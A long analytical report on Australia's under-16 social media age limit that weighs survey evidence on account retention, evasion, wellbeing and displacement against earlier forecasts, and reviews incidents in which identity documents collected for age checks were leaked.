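When parliament passed the law in November 2024, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it would not work perfectly and compared it to the ban on selling alcohol to under-18s, which some teenagers get around. He gave no figure for how far use would fall, so almost any fall would fit his forecast. The government was still making the alcohol comparison in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

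The plan for eSafety's evaluation is easier to check. It predicted that platforms would remove under-16s' existing accounts and prevent new ones, and that benefits would follow only if platforms checked ages consistently and effectively.

YouTube told a Senate committee in October 2025 that the law would be extremely difficult to enforce. Academic critics mostly objected to the policy itself. Queensland University of Technology's *Demystifying Australia's teen social media ban* (2025) called it "overly blunt" and asked for regulation based on evidence and consultation with children. Account figures can't show whether that objection is right.

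In a survey about the coming age limit, most teenagers said they intended to keep using social media, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media*.

### How many children kept their accounts

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave in November and December 2025 with their answers in March and April 2026. The table shows the percentage of all 803 who had their own account on a platform, and the percentage who had used it in the past four weeks.

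| Platform | Account, before | Account, three months after | Use, before | Use, three months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2 | 23.3 | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| Snapchat | 28.6 | 23.3 | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| TikTok | 28.2 | 21.7 | 35.8 | 34.6 |
| Instagram | 21.6 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Facebook | 12.4 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| Any of the ten restricted platforms | 52.4 | 42.1 | 85.9 | 81.5 |

The falls in account holding on Instagram and Facebook are small enough to be due to chance. Use fell much less than account holding, partly because the law restricts only accounts. A 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in or scroll through TikTok on a sibling's phone.

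Because eSafety questioned the same children twice, it could also see who had lost their accounts. Of all the children, 37 percent had an account both times, 13 percent had one before the limit but none afterwards, and 5 percent had gained one. Dividing the first two figures by the 52.4 percent who started with an account gives the share who kept one and the share who lost them all:

37 ÷ 52.4 = 71 percent still had an account

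13 ÷ 52.4 = 25 percent no longer had any

The remaining few percent were unsure or preferred not to say. Most children who lost all their accounts kept using the platforms without one. Only 3 percent of all children, or about 6 percent of the original account holders, had lost all their accounts and stopped using the platforms.

The survey has no comparison group. Three months is too short for the children's ageing to matter much, but the two rounds took place at different times of year. Some children may also have hidden their accounts because they knew they weren't supposed to have them, which would make the limit look more effective than it was.

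Parents reported a steeper fall. In a separate eSafety survey of 898 parents in January and February 2026, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7 to 31.3 percent, according to eSafety's compliance update of March 2026. The children's own answers are probably more reliable, because by March a third of parents whose child had recently used social media did not know about it, up from under a quarter before the limit.

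Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 16, also from before the limit to three months after it, and found little change in use. Many of the teenagers still used their own accounts, and others used alternative or shared ones, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). With a sample of 408, the margin of error for a share near half is about 5 percentage points, although following the same people narrows that somewhat. The study could therefore have missed a fall as small as the 4.4 points in eSafety's panel.

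A smaller survey from July 2026 suggests that little changed over the following months. Of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or created one, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Those numbers add up to 162, so at least 26 teenagers, nearly half of those who had lost an account, still had another or had opened a new one. Daily use among the 136 was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small and the two groups were different teenagers, but comparing them avoids the problem of children using social media more as they grow older.

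### Why children kept their accounts

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account for the reasons. They could choose more than one.

| Reason | Share of children who still had an account |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| Their account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
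| A parent helped them get round the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after the platform closed the old one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

Half of these children used at least one platform without having to evade anything. The limit failed to keep them off mainly because of weak compliance, whereas the US state laws lost much of their effect because adults seem to have used VPNs.

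A false birth date is evasion, but many children may have entered theirs years before the law existed, to get past the minimum age of 13 that grew out of COPPA. Those dates could also make them appear to be 16 or over. eSafety told platforms in 2025 that a self-declared age was not enough.

The surveys by Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, described below, found much more evasion. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 57 percent reported that they had lied to an age check or seen others do so. For using a parent's or older sibling's account, the figure was 42 percent, and for using a VPN it was 30 percent. Because they include what teenagers saw others do, these figures overstate what the teenagers did themselves. But 64 percent of that age group had not had an account removed, which fits eSafety's finding.

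eSafety's compliance update criticised several practices at the platforms:

- Some sent messages encouraging children to take an age check even when the children had already said they were under 16.
- Some let a child repeat the same check until it judged her to be 16 or over.
- Parents often had no easy way to report an underage account.

Repeated attempts can defeat even a fairly good check. Suppose a face scan wrongly passes a particular 14-year-old one time in five. If each attempt were independent, she would have a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). In practice her results would be similar each time because her face is the same, but better lighting or a different expression might be enough to get her through.

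Even if platforms had asked every child they missed and removed all of them, about half of the 42 percent, or 21 percent of all children, would still have had an account. The real figure would be higher, because a child YouTube had never asked might also have a TikTok account with a false birth date.

eSafety enforces the law, so it has some reason to blame the platforms and not the policy. Its conclusion nevertheless rests on what children said, and the parents it surveyed said the same. Two-thirds of those whose child still had an account said that a platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age.

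### What happened to 4.7 million accounts

In January 2026 eSafety announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. By March they had blocked more than 300,000 others. The platforms supplied these figures in response to compulsory legal notices from eSafety. The figures seem hard to reconcile with a survey in which 71 percent of previous account holders still had an account.

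The announcement gave the number of accounts, not children, and one child may have several accounts, on the same platform or on different ones. Platforms also had to close unused accounts, since a child could otherwise return to an old one. Some companies run several services through a single login and may have blocked a child from a restricted service the child had never opened.

The survey allows a rough estimate of how many of these accounts were in use. The shares for all ten platforms add up to 136 accounts per 100 children before the limit and 110 afterwards. Australia has roughly 2 million children aged 10 to 15, so they would have had about 2.7 million accounts in use before the limit and 2.2 million three months later, a net loss of about half a million.

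This estimate misses children under 10 and counts only one account per child on each platform. Still, 4.7 million is more than the total number of accounts that children in the survey's age range seem to have been using. Many of the 4.7 million must have been idle, duplicates or blocked as a precaution. So platforms can truthfully report removing millions of accounts even though only about one account holder in four lost all their accounts.

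### A forecast from a tipping point

The best-documented forecast about the limit appeared after it had begun. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and early April 2026. Of the 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8 percent had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1 percent of those aged 16 to 18, whom the limit doesn't cover. The researchers took the older group's rate as the counterfactual and calculated how many of the younger group were staying off because of the limit, which they later called adherence:

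1 − (63.8 ÷ 87.1) = 27 percent

This estimate depends on the comparison group. Use rises with age, and 81 percent of the 16-year-olds had used a platform. Adherence would be 21 percent measured against that rate, and 35 percent measured against the 97.5 percent rate among American 14- and 15-year-olds. The measure also counts teenagers who watch YouTube without logging in as not adhering, although the law allows this.

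To check whether teenagers were hiding their use, the researchers also asked the question in a form that mixes chance into the answers, so nobody can tell what any one person did. The result was 64.5 percent, almost the same as before.

The forecast assumes that social media is worth more to a teenager when her friends use it, so she may be willing to leave only if enough others do. In a second survey, of 328 teenagers, the researchers asked what share of their peers would have to leave before they would. The 14- and 15-year-olds answered 68 percent on average, but believed that only 30 percent had left.

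The share of teenagers willing to stay off depends on how many of their peers do. If the share willing is smaller than the share staying off, some of those who left will return, which persuades others to return, until the two shares are equal. In the survey answers, the share willing was smaller at almost every level of peers staying off, and the two shares were equal at about 15 percent.

A simpler question gave a similar result. The researchers asked teenagers who were staying off whether they would continue if only a third of their peers did, and about 42 percent said no. If only the other 58 percent stayed off, adherence would fall from 27 percent to about 16 percent.

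Of the teenagers surveyed, 44 percent also thought that teenagers who followed the limit were less popular, and only 5 percent thought they were more popular. *Why Bans Fail* therefore forecast that adherence was more likely to fall than to rise, unless platforms introduced stricter checks or removed underage accounts automatically.

### What the follow-up found

Two of the researchers surveyed 792 teenagers in June 2026, including 423 from the earlier surveys. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, past-week use had risen from 64 to 92 percent and adherence had fallen to 6 percent, according to Max Planck Society's *Social media*. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), the revised and retitled paper by Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, reports that adherence fell from about 25 to 5 percent.

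The forecast correctly predicted a fall in adherence, but adherence fell well below the predicted 15 percent. The fall may also be smaller than it looks. The June rate of use, 92 percent, is higher than the 87 percent used as the counterfactual in April, so keeping that counterfactual would make adherence negative. A result of 6 percent requires a counterfactual of about 98 percent. If reported use among older teenagers rose that much, something other than the limit was raising it, such as the season or a difference between the surveys. In that case, use among 14- and 15-year-olds would have risen to about 72 percent even with no change in adherence, which leaves about 20 points of the 28-point rise for the forecast to explain.

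The April figure may also have been unusually low. At about the same time, eSafety found that 81.5 percent of 10- to 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform. Its question covered four weeks instead of one, but the children it surveyed were younger and should have used social media less. Adherence also fell sharply among the 93 teenagers in the age group who answered both surveys, so a change of sample can't explain the whole fall.

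Some evidence supports the researchers' explanation. In June, half of the teenagers said they had left at least one platform and returned once they realised that most others were carrying on. Sixty-three percent said more of their friends were using social media than a month earlier. But teenagers may also have returned because they gradually discovered how easy it was to open a new account, which would produce the same decline without any tipping point.

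eSafety's panel offers a more hopeful sign for the limit. The share of children who said that most children their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent in three months. The share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. *Why Bans Fail* allowed that future 14-year-olds who had never had an account might find it easier to stay off. Nobody can test that until today's younger children reach that age.

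Two of the paper's authors have a financial interest in alternatives to the limit. Leonardo Bursztyn founded and runs NOMO Technologies, which develops digital wellness tools, Angela Duckworth advises it, and both own shares. They disclosed this and said the company had no role in the research. The interest matters more for the paper's recommendations, which include limits on time spent, than for its survey results. The paper reports that 72 percent of under-16s would prefer an app that helps them limit their own use to an outright ban, but the teenagers most attached to social media had an obvious reason to choose the app.

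### Enforcement so far

At the end of March 2026, eSafety said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and aimed to decide on enforcement action by the middle of the year. It needed more than a count of underage accounts to make that decision, because a court decides which steps were reasonable given the platform's service and the technology available.

On 29 June the government proposed raising the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. "There are still too many children on social media," Albanese said, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). The bill would also let eSafety demand evidence from platforms and other companies, such as app stores and age-check providers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* that the evidence could include board minutes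 and internal emails.

By October the higher penalty and the new powers were in place, according to 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Bloomberg interview. It gave the new maximum as A$109.2 million, about US$76 million. The increase from A$99 million is probably because Australian law sets fines in units that rise with inflation. Communications minister Anika Wells said she expected legal action against all five platforms and that the eSafety commissioner was using the powers "to prepare her case", as Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *Social media ban*. The regulator was still collecting evidence ten months after the limit began.

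In October a class action also accused Meta of harming children (de Guzman, 2026, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*). Meta says its compliance is improving. In December it told reporters that it was using AI to find underage accounts, had made reporting easier for parents and was doing more to stop children from registering again, according to The Straits Times.

eSafety surveyed children again in June and July, but appears not to have published the results by early December. Its next survey, due in November and December, is the first that could show any effect of the new powers.

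So far, the forecast that most under-16s would stay on social media has come true, and the government's looser forecast of a reduction has partly come true. It is still unclear whether the limit can be enforced, because nobody has yet enforced it. British pornography sites introduced age checks once Ofcom began investigating and fining them, so a platform's failure to ask for age is not evidence that it can't. YouTube was an unusual forecaster because the outcome depended partly on its own actions. Account holding fell more on YouTube than on any other platform, but 49 percent of the children who still had a YouTube account said it had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

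## Repeated surveys in Australia: isolation, displacement and wellbeing

Critics of the Australian age limit predicted that children who lost their accounts would become lonely and turn to riskier websites, while supporters predicted better sleep and mental health. Most account holders still had an account three months after the limit took effect, so these predictions have barely been tested. The best evidence so far comes from eSafety's panel of 803 children, who also answered questions about their mood, sleep and free time in both survey rounds.

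### Who predicted harm, and who predicted benefits

In October 2024 more than 140 Australian and foreign experts signed an open letter opposing the limit. According to a summary by the Young and Resilient Research Centre (2024) at Western Sydney University, whose co-directors helped to organise the letter, the signatories doubted that age checks would work. They also predicted that platforms would have less reason to build safety features for younger children if those children were not supposed to be there.

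A month later some of the same people made stronger forecasts in ChildFund Australia's *Experts call for greater scrutiny of government's ‘rushed’ social media ban* (2024). Amanda Third, one of the co-directors, said the limit would cut children off from their peers. Daniel Angus of Queensland University of Technology said it would push young people into "darker digital spaces", and he thought young men in particular might end up on platforms that promote misogyny and hate speech. The group also expected children who evaded the limit to find it harder to ask for help, because they should not have been on the platform.

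The mental-health organisations Beyond Blue, Headspace, ReachOut and the Black Dog Institute were among those who said the ban would stop young people from getting essential support, InSight+ (2024) reported. ReachOut had found that 73 percent of young people used social media for mental health support, and that half of those with mental health difficulties used it in place of professional help, according to LGBTIQ+ Health Australia's *Leading mental health organisations say proposed ban won’t make social media safe*. Those figures don't measure how many young people would lose support under the ban, since some could find help elsewhere. Orygen (2024), a youth mental-health institute, called age limits short-sighted and ineffective, and described the relationship between social media and mental health as "complex and bidirectional".

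Other critics named the children they thought most at risk:

- People with Disability Australia's *Submission to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee* (2024) warned that the limit could isolate disabled young people.
- LGBTIQ+ Health Australia's *Submission on Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* stressed the loss of peer support and affirming information.
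- Australian Psychological Society's *Psychologists call for consideration for young Aus* added neurodivergent children and those in rural or isolated communities.

*Under-16 social media ban abandons LGBTIQA+ and marginalised youth*, a Monash Lens article published after the limit began, stated as fact that LGBTIQA+ young people had lost their online communities on 10 December, and predicted a summer of "isolation and loneliness".

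Prime Minister Albanese justified the limit by saying social media exposed children to bullying and harmful material. Safe on Social, an online-safety company, told a Senate committee that even a 10 percent reduction in harm would be progress, according to Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. In its evaluation plan, eSafety expects children to spend less time on restricted platforms, encounter less harm and do more healthy activities in the short term, with better mental health in the medium to long term. When eSafety asked parents in the panel before the limit took effect, around half expected it to benefit Australian children, for example through less bullying and more time outdoors.

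### Mood, sleep and free time after three months

eSafety reported a change only if a difference as large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. By that standard, most of the children's answers did not change. They rated their sleep and self-esteem about the same as before, and they spent as much time on sport, on art and music, and with friends and family. The table shows results that bear on the forecasts.

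| Measure | Before | Three months after | eSafety's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing score (higher is better) | 18.4 | 18.0 | No change |
| Distress score (higher is worse) | 11.4 | 10.0 | No change |
| Homework outside school (1 = never, 5 = five or more times a week) | 3.3 | 3.6 | Rise |
| Children who message or call online at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% | Rise |
| Children who play online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% | Rise |
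| Parents who worry their child will miss out if they don't do as other parents do | 27.7% | 28.4% | No change |

The increase in homework, which supporters of the law would welcome, may be due to the timing of the surveys. The first ran late in the school year and into the summer holidays, and the second ran during term.

eSafety described distress as unchanged, although the score fell by 1.4 points. The score is the sum of answers to six questions and has a range of 24 points. With 785 children answering, a fall that large should have easily passed eSafety's statistical test, unless their scores were spread far more widely than is normal for such scales. eSafety did not explain the discrepancy, so there may be an error in the table or the test.

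If the fall is real, it is one of the best signs of benefit in the survey, but the limit may not have caused it. Many children have exams at the end of the school year, and some were dreading the limit itself. One told eSafety before it began that thinking about it made them anxious. The average wellbeing score also worsened slightly, although the median rose.

### Did children move to worse places?

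Messaging rose more than any other online activity in the survey. Some of this increase looks like displacement. One parent said their daughter had swapped phone numbers with her friends before the limit and started a WhatsApp group. This should reassure critics who predicted isolation, since children who message their friends every day have not lost touch with them.

But most of the increase in messaging probably did not come from children replacing social media. Girls messaged more often but used social media just as much. Boys used social media slightly less, but their messaging did not rise significantly. If children were replacing social media with messaging, messaging should have increased more among boys. eSafety acknowledged that the shifts might be ordinary fluctuations in what children use.

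The share of children who had used Pinterest, an image-sharing site that eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent. Reddit use rose from 6.1 to 9.4 percent, although it is one of the ten restricted platforms. The share of children with a Reddit account stayed at 3.6 percent, so the extra visitors were apparently reading without logging in. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

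There was little sign of a move to "darker digital spaces". Use of 4chan, a forum known for extreme content, rose from zero to 0.2 percent, or about two children. Use of Kick, a livestreaming site that the limit also covers, rose from 0.2 to 1.1 percent. A survey of 803 children would miss a small group who moved to extremist forums, and eSafety did not ask about every such forum. Angus had described the move as a very good chance if young people lost access to mainstream platforms. His forecast has not come true so far, but most young people did not lose access.

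### Parents who did not know

The clearest bad result is that, among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. The share rose from 20.2 to 33.2 percent for girls and from 35.4 to 49.1 percent for children aged 10 to 12. The smaller rise among 13- to 15-year-olds could be due to chance.

This fits the critics' forecast that the limit would drive children's use out of adults' sight. A parent who doesn't know a child uses Snapchat can't help with a problem there. One parent in the eSafety survey reported that a child had deleted the apps and then started using them again "sneakily".

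Other explanations are possible. Some parents may have assumed that the law had worked, and eSafety suggested that publicity before the limit may have made parents unusually attentive at the time of the first survey. The panel's answers about games support the second explanation. Among parents whose children played online games, the share who definitely knew about it fell from 80.7 to 69.1 percent, even though the law does not cover games, so parents may have become less sure about several of their children's online activities at once. However, the share who knew about their children's messaging hardly changed.

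The three-month survey did not cover whether children became less willing to ask for help. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* lists help-seeking among the outcomes that the full study will measure.

Michael Dezuanni, another Queensland University of Technology academic, had forecast a heavy workload for parents if platforms made them supervise their children's accounts. Parents reported no more stress over social media and no more effort in supporting their children than before. However, his forecast depended on platforms requiring this supervision, and the survey did not ask whether they had.

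### Children's own forecasts

Before the limit began, eSafety asked the children how they thought it would affect them. Three months after it began, eSafety asked the same children how it had affected them.

| Effect on the child | Expected before | Reported three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 43.8% | 19.9% |
| None | 29.0% | 65.4% |
| Positive | 19.3% | 11.5% |

Children overestimated both the harms and the benefits, and they overestimated the harms more. The share who reported harm was 45 percent of the share who had expected it, compared with 60 percent for benefits. The difference between expected and reported effects was greatest among 13- to 15-year-olds, of whom 22.3 percent had expected no effect and 61 percent reported none.

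The children were predicting the effects of a law that was supposed to close their accounts, and for most of them it didn't, so this does not show that they predicted badly. Among those who had an account before the limit, 34.7 percent said a platform had closed one because of the law, or about 18 percent of all the children. If the harm was concentrated among those children, their fears may have been about right. eSafety questioned the same children twice and could report results for this group separately, but it has not published them.

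The harm that children described was mostly trouble keeping in touch, as critics had predicted. Some missed group chats about sport or school assignments, and one teenager wrote, "I feel more isolated and distant from everyone in my life". But the share of children who mentioned problems with communication or connection fell from "some" before the limit, which eSafety defines as 10 to 39 percent, to "a small proportion" afterwards, which it defines as 1 to 9 percent.

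Weak enforcement can also isolate children. One parent described a 14-year-old who gave up Snapchat when the law changed and enjoyed being off it, but went back because friends were still using it and the child felt excluded. If the friends had all left too, the child might have counted as a success for the age limit.

*Australia Social Media Ban* (2026), a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, had much more positive results. A majority of Australian parents and children reported positive outcomes for children's mental health, even though half of the children kept at least some accounts. The gap between this majority and eSafety's 11.5 percent is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and it probably reflects different questions or a different sample. People who support a policy may also be more likely to credit it with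 improvements. eSafety's scores for wellbeing and distress are a better guide because the children answered the same standard questions both times, without having to judge the law.

### Why "no change" settles little

Only about 13 percent of the 803 children in the panel went from having an account to having none. Averaging over all 803 makes any effect on that group look smaller, so the panel does not prove that the limit neither helped nor hurt.

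Suppose that losing every account improves a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely children's scores are spread, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.) If nobody else was affected, the average for the whole panel would rise by:

0.13 × 0.2 = 0.026, or about 0.03 standard deviations

The smallest change that the panel could reliably detect is much bigger. For a survey that questions the same people twice, it is roughly:

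(2.58 + 0.84) × √(2 × (1 − r) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of children and r is the correlation between a child's first and second scores. The 2.58 comes from eSafety's 1 percent threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. With 803 children and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the result is 3.42 × √(1 ÷ 803), or about 0.12 standard deviations, which is more than four times the expected change. A correlation of 0.7 would lower it to 0.09, but eSafety weighted its sample to match the population, which usually makes a survey less precise.

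The average would rise by 0.12 standard deviations only if the children who lost their accounts improved by about 0.9 standard deviations, a very large effect for a change in social media rules. Detecting an average change of 0.026 standard deviations would take a panel of about 17,000 children.

The average can hide harm in the same way. If 2 percent of children lost their main source of support and their wellbeing fell by a full standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. The panel would not detect a fall that small either, although 2 percent of Australia's 10- to 15-year-olds is about 40,000 children. So the survey is decent evidence against a large effect on most children, in either direction, but almost no evidence against a serious effect on a few.

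The calculation leaves out children who lost one account but kept another, and children whose friends left. Both groups might also have felt some effect. Counting them would make the expected change larger, but probably not large enough to detect.

eSafety plans to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them, which would avoid the dilution. In the three-month sample that first group has only about 104 children, so the comparison could pick up only changes of about a third of a standard deviation or more. The two groups may also differ in other ways, because a child who accepts losing an account may never have cared much about it.

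The panel's other weakness, its lack of a comparison group, was partly avoidable. The follow-up also included 218 teenagers who were 16 or 17 by then and no longer covered by the limit, but eSafety left out their answers. Those answers would have shown whether distress also fell among teenagers who could keep their accounts. Such a small group could reveal only differences of at least about a quarter of a standard deviation, and older teenagers have their own exams, which could affect their distress. They would still have been a useful check on the larger changes, such as the rise in messaging.

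In the study by Barnes and colleagues, daily social media use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). The older teenagers, whom the limit doesn't cover, are a useful comparison because the rise in their use suggests that the limit may have held back an increase among the younger group.

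### The children said to be most at risk

The forecasts about vulnerable groups are the hardest to check because the survey included few children from some of them. Of the 803 children in eSafety's analysis, 11 were trans or gender-diverse. The full follow-up sample of 1,021 included 54 Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander children and 224 children from regional and remote areas. By the formula above, the wellbeing of 54 children would have to change by almost half a standard deviation for the survey to detect the change reliably. eSafety has deferred analysis of these groups, along with children with disabilities and LGBTIQ+ children more broadly, to later rounds with larger samples.

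Even those rounds may miss the children critics worry about most, because eSafety recruited each child together with a parent. A gay teenager who relies on online friends because his parents would disapprove of his being gay is less likely to take part in such a survey, and may answer less frankly if he does.

Minus18, a charity for LGBTIQ+ young people, has seen some of these children directly. Its general manager, Adrian Murdoch, said the limit had had a "mixed and inconsistent" effect, according to AAP's *Queer youth seek connection in wake of social media ban*. He said many young people had stayed connected through existing channels, while others had moved to unmonitored spaces, where they might not ask for help for fear of getting into trouble. Critics forecast both problems in 2024, but Murdoch gave no numbers, and his group campaigns for the young people concerned. More than 90 percent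 of the queer young people Minus18 surveyed said social media had helped them find queer friends, which is evidence of what they stood to lose. Minus18 responded by opening a free, moderated server on the chat service Discord for those aged 13 to 19, so some young people have moved to a safer place.

Helpline and clinical records could reveal serious harm to a small group more quickly than a survey. But no helpline or health service appears to have published figures that compare the months before and after the limit. Kids Helpline, a national counselling service, has recorded a 6 percent rise in suicide-related contacts since 2020, according to NITV's *Data suggests suicide concerns rising among First Nations youth* (2026). Most of that period came before the limit, so the figure doesn't show whether the limit caused or prevented harm. There also seems to be no published count of complaints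 from children or parents about lost support.

eSafety plans to use administrative records and data from children's phones in its evaluation. Even a well-timed helpline figure would need careful reading, because calls could rise if lonely children had nowhere else to turn or if children who used to seek help on Instagram found a trained counsellor instead.

### "It will take years"

Supporters reply that it is too early to judge. eSafety argued that children's lives could hardly change while platforms were failing to remove their accounts. Its academic partner agreed. Stanford University's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* said the figure most worth remembering was that platforms had not yet asked half of the remaining account holders about their age. The Australian study of 408 teenagers, by researchers with no role in enforcing the law, also said that the full effects might take years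 to emerge and would probably depend on how consistently platforms checked ages.

This reply is reasonable, because eSafety's plan made the benefits conditional on effective age checks. Critics can also say that their forecasts can't be tested until the limit is properly enforced, because a limit that left most children's accounts open could not have isolated most children. Neither side can count the April results as a victory. Platforms have also urged caution about the early data, according to iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data* (2026), though they had an interest in doing so while the government was considering higher penalties.

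A forecast is not worth much if its test can always be put off for another year, so it needs a result that would count against it. The supporters' forecast would have failed if platforms closed nearly all under-16s' accounts and distress and sleep were no better two years later than among comparable children elsewhere. The forecast of isolation would have failed if the same children saw and messaged their friends as often as before.

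Better enforcement would also make the effects easier to detect. If all of the 52 percent of children who had accounts lost them, and their wellbeing improved by 0.2 standard deviations each, average wellbeing across all the children would rise by about 0.10 standard deviations. The full panel, which began with more than 4,000 children, could detect a change of about 0.06 if few families dropped out.

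Such a test needs social media use to fall, but so far it may be rising. CNA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban* (2026) reported in August that 10- to 15-year-olds were using TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat more, based on data from Qustodio, an app that parents install to monitor and limit their children's devices. Families who install such an app are not typical, but their children should be among the easiest to keep off social media.

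Supporters' strongest argument concerns children who have never had an account. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports University of New South Wales research suggesting that the age at which children first use social media, along with parents and schools, may matter as much for their mental health as restricting access. If that is right, the main beneficiaries would be children who start later because of the limit, rather than teenagers who lost accounts they already had. A child who is 9 now will turn 13 in about 2030, but eSafety's last planned survey is at the end of 2027.

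## Incident reports and court rulings: leaked identity data, blocked adults and withdrawn services

Surveys miss some of the harms that critics predicted, because thefts of identity documents may be years apart and the closure of a small website is a single event. Surveys also cannot establish whether a law violates the right to free speech. The evidence on these predictions comes from journalists, company statements and court judgments. A confirmed case proves that a harm can happen, but not how common it is. To estimate that, researchers need the total number of cases and the number of occasions on which one could have occurred, and they rarely have either.

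### Leaks of identity documents

Critics forecast that age checks would create stores of private data for hackers to steal. Techdirt's *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached* (June 2024) made this argument after a breach at a company that verified identities for Uber, TikTok and others. The forecast didn't specify when a breach would happen or how large it would be, so even a small leak would fulfil it.

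The clearest case became public in October 2025, when the chat service Discord said that someone had broken into the systems of 5CA, a company that handled some of its customer support, and demanded a ransom. Turner's *Discord Warns 70,000 Users May Have Had ID Images Accessed* puts the number of Discord users at more than 200 million. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the intruder may have obtained photos of the government IDs of about 70,000 users, which 5CA had used to review users' appeals about their age. Discord had first spoken of "a small number" of images, and Cyber Daily's *Discord updates breach disclosure, government IDs of tens of thousands compromised* (2025) noted that some observers thought 70,000 was still too low.

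It is unclear whether any law required Discord to collect these documents, and Discord named none in its statement. Windows Central's *Hackers infiltrate Discord's ID checks, and it's bad news* linked the breach to the UK's Online Safety Act, which had made age checks compulsory on many platforms that July. But the 70,000 users were spread around the world, and Discord did not say how many were British. COPPA doesn't require services to collect passports to settle disputes about age. When Discord extended its age checks in 2026, EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) described the decision as voluntary.

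The 70,000 exposed IDs come to about 1 for every 2,900 Discord users, but most users never sent an ID and so had none to leak. The leak rate depends on how many people sent an ID to 5CA, which Discord has not published. If 5CA kept every photo, the intruder may have reached nearly all of them. Ofcom counted 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, or roughly 1,000 for each ID exposed at Discord, but this is not a leak rate because most of those checks were at other services and many may not have involved a document.

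A much larger leak followed in September 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that criminals were selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. Krebs found his own among them, with a timestamp from a day he had rented a car from Hertz. He traced the scans to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents for car rental firms, shops and cannabis dispensaries. IDScan has since confirmed a breach without saying how many people it affected (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*).

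Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) concluded from this that "there is no safe age verification", and pointed out that IDScan also checks ages online for technology companies. However, the licences Krebs could trace came from car rentals and probably from one cannabis dispensary, where customers hand over their licence in person. The leak would probably have been nearly as large without any state online child-safety laws. It is therefore weak evidence that these laws have caused such losses, though it is good evidence of what can happen when a company stores millions of IDs.

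The IDScan case also shows how misleading an average can be, because a leak at one careless company can be close to certain even if the risk from a typical age check is tiny. IDScan says it does more than 21 million verifications a month, or about 700,000 a day. The criminals' collection grew by nearly 400,000 licences in a single day. If those were all new scans, the criminals were taking more than half of what the company processed, but they may have been uploading a backlog.

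The size of a leak also depends on how long a company keeps the documents. Discord said that information submitted in a test with another supplier, Persona, could be stored for up to seven days (Fortune, 2026). A supplier that checks 10,000 IDs a day could leak 70,000 at once if it deletes them after a week, or 3.65 million if it keeps them for a year. To limit this risk, Australia bars platforms from demanding government identity documents, according to the Associated Press.

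The prediction of leaks therefore partly came true. Documents that people sent to prove their age did leak, but nobody has shown that any of the four laws led a company to hold them.

### Adults who lost access

An adult can lose access to a lawful service if a check misjudges her age, she refuses to hand over her data, or the service blocks her whole state.

Misjudgements are the hardest to count. The Discord breach provides some evidence, because all 70,000 people affected had contested a decision about their age. Some may have been children appealing against correct decisions, and others may have been 15-year-olds whom Discord had wrongly taken for 12, but it is hard to believe that none were adults. The breach doesn't show how often checks wrongly turn adults away, but even a low rate would affect many people. If all of Ofcom's 69 million checks had been on adults, and 1 percent had wrongly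 failed them, there would have been 690,000 wrong refusals in six months.

Refusal to verify age is easier to see but no easier to measure, because a fall in a site's visits can include people who kept watching through a VPN. The best evidence on lost viewing is the American browsing data, in which about a fifth of the restricted viewing stopped. Supporters can count this as reduced access to pornography, but it was also lawful viewing by adults, so it also supports the critics' claim of over-blocking.

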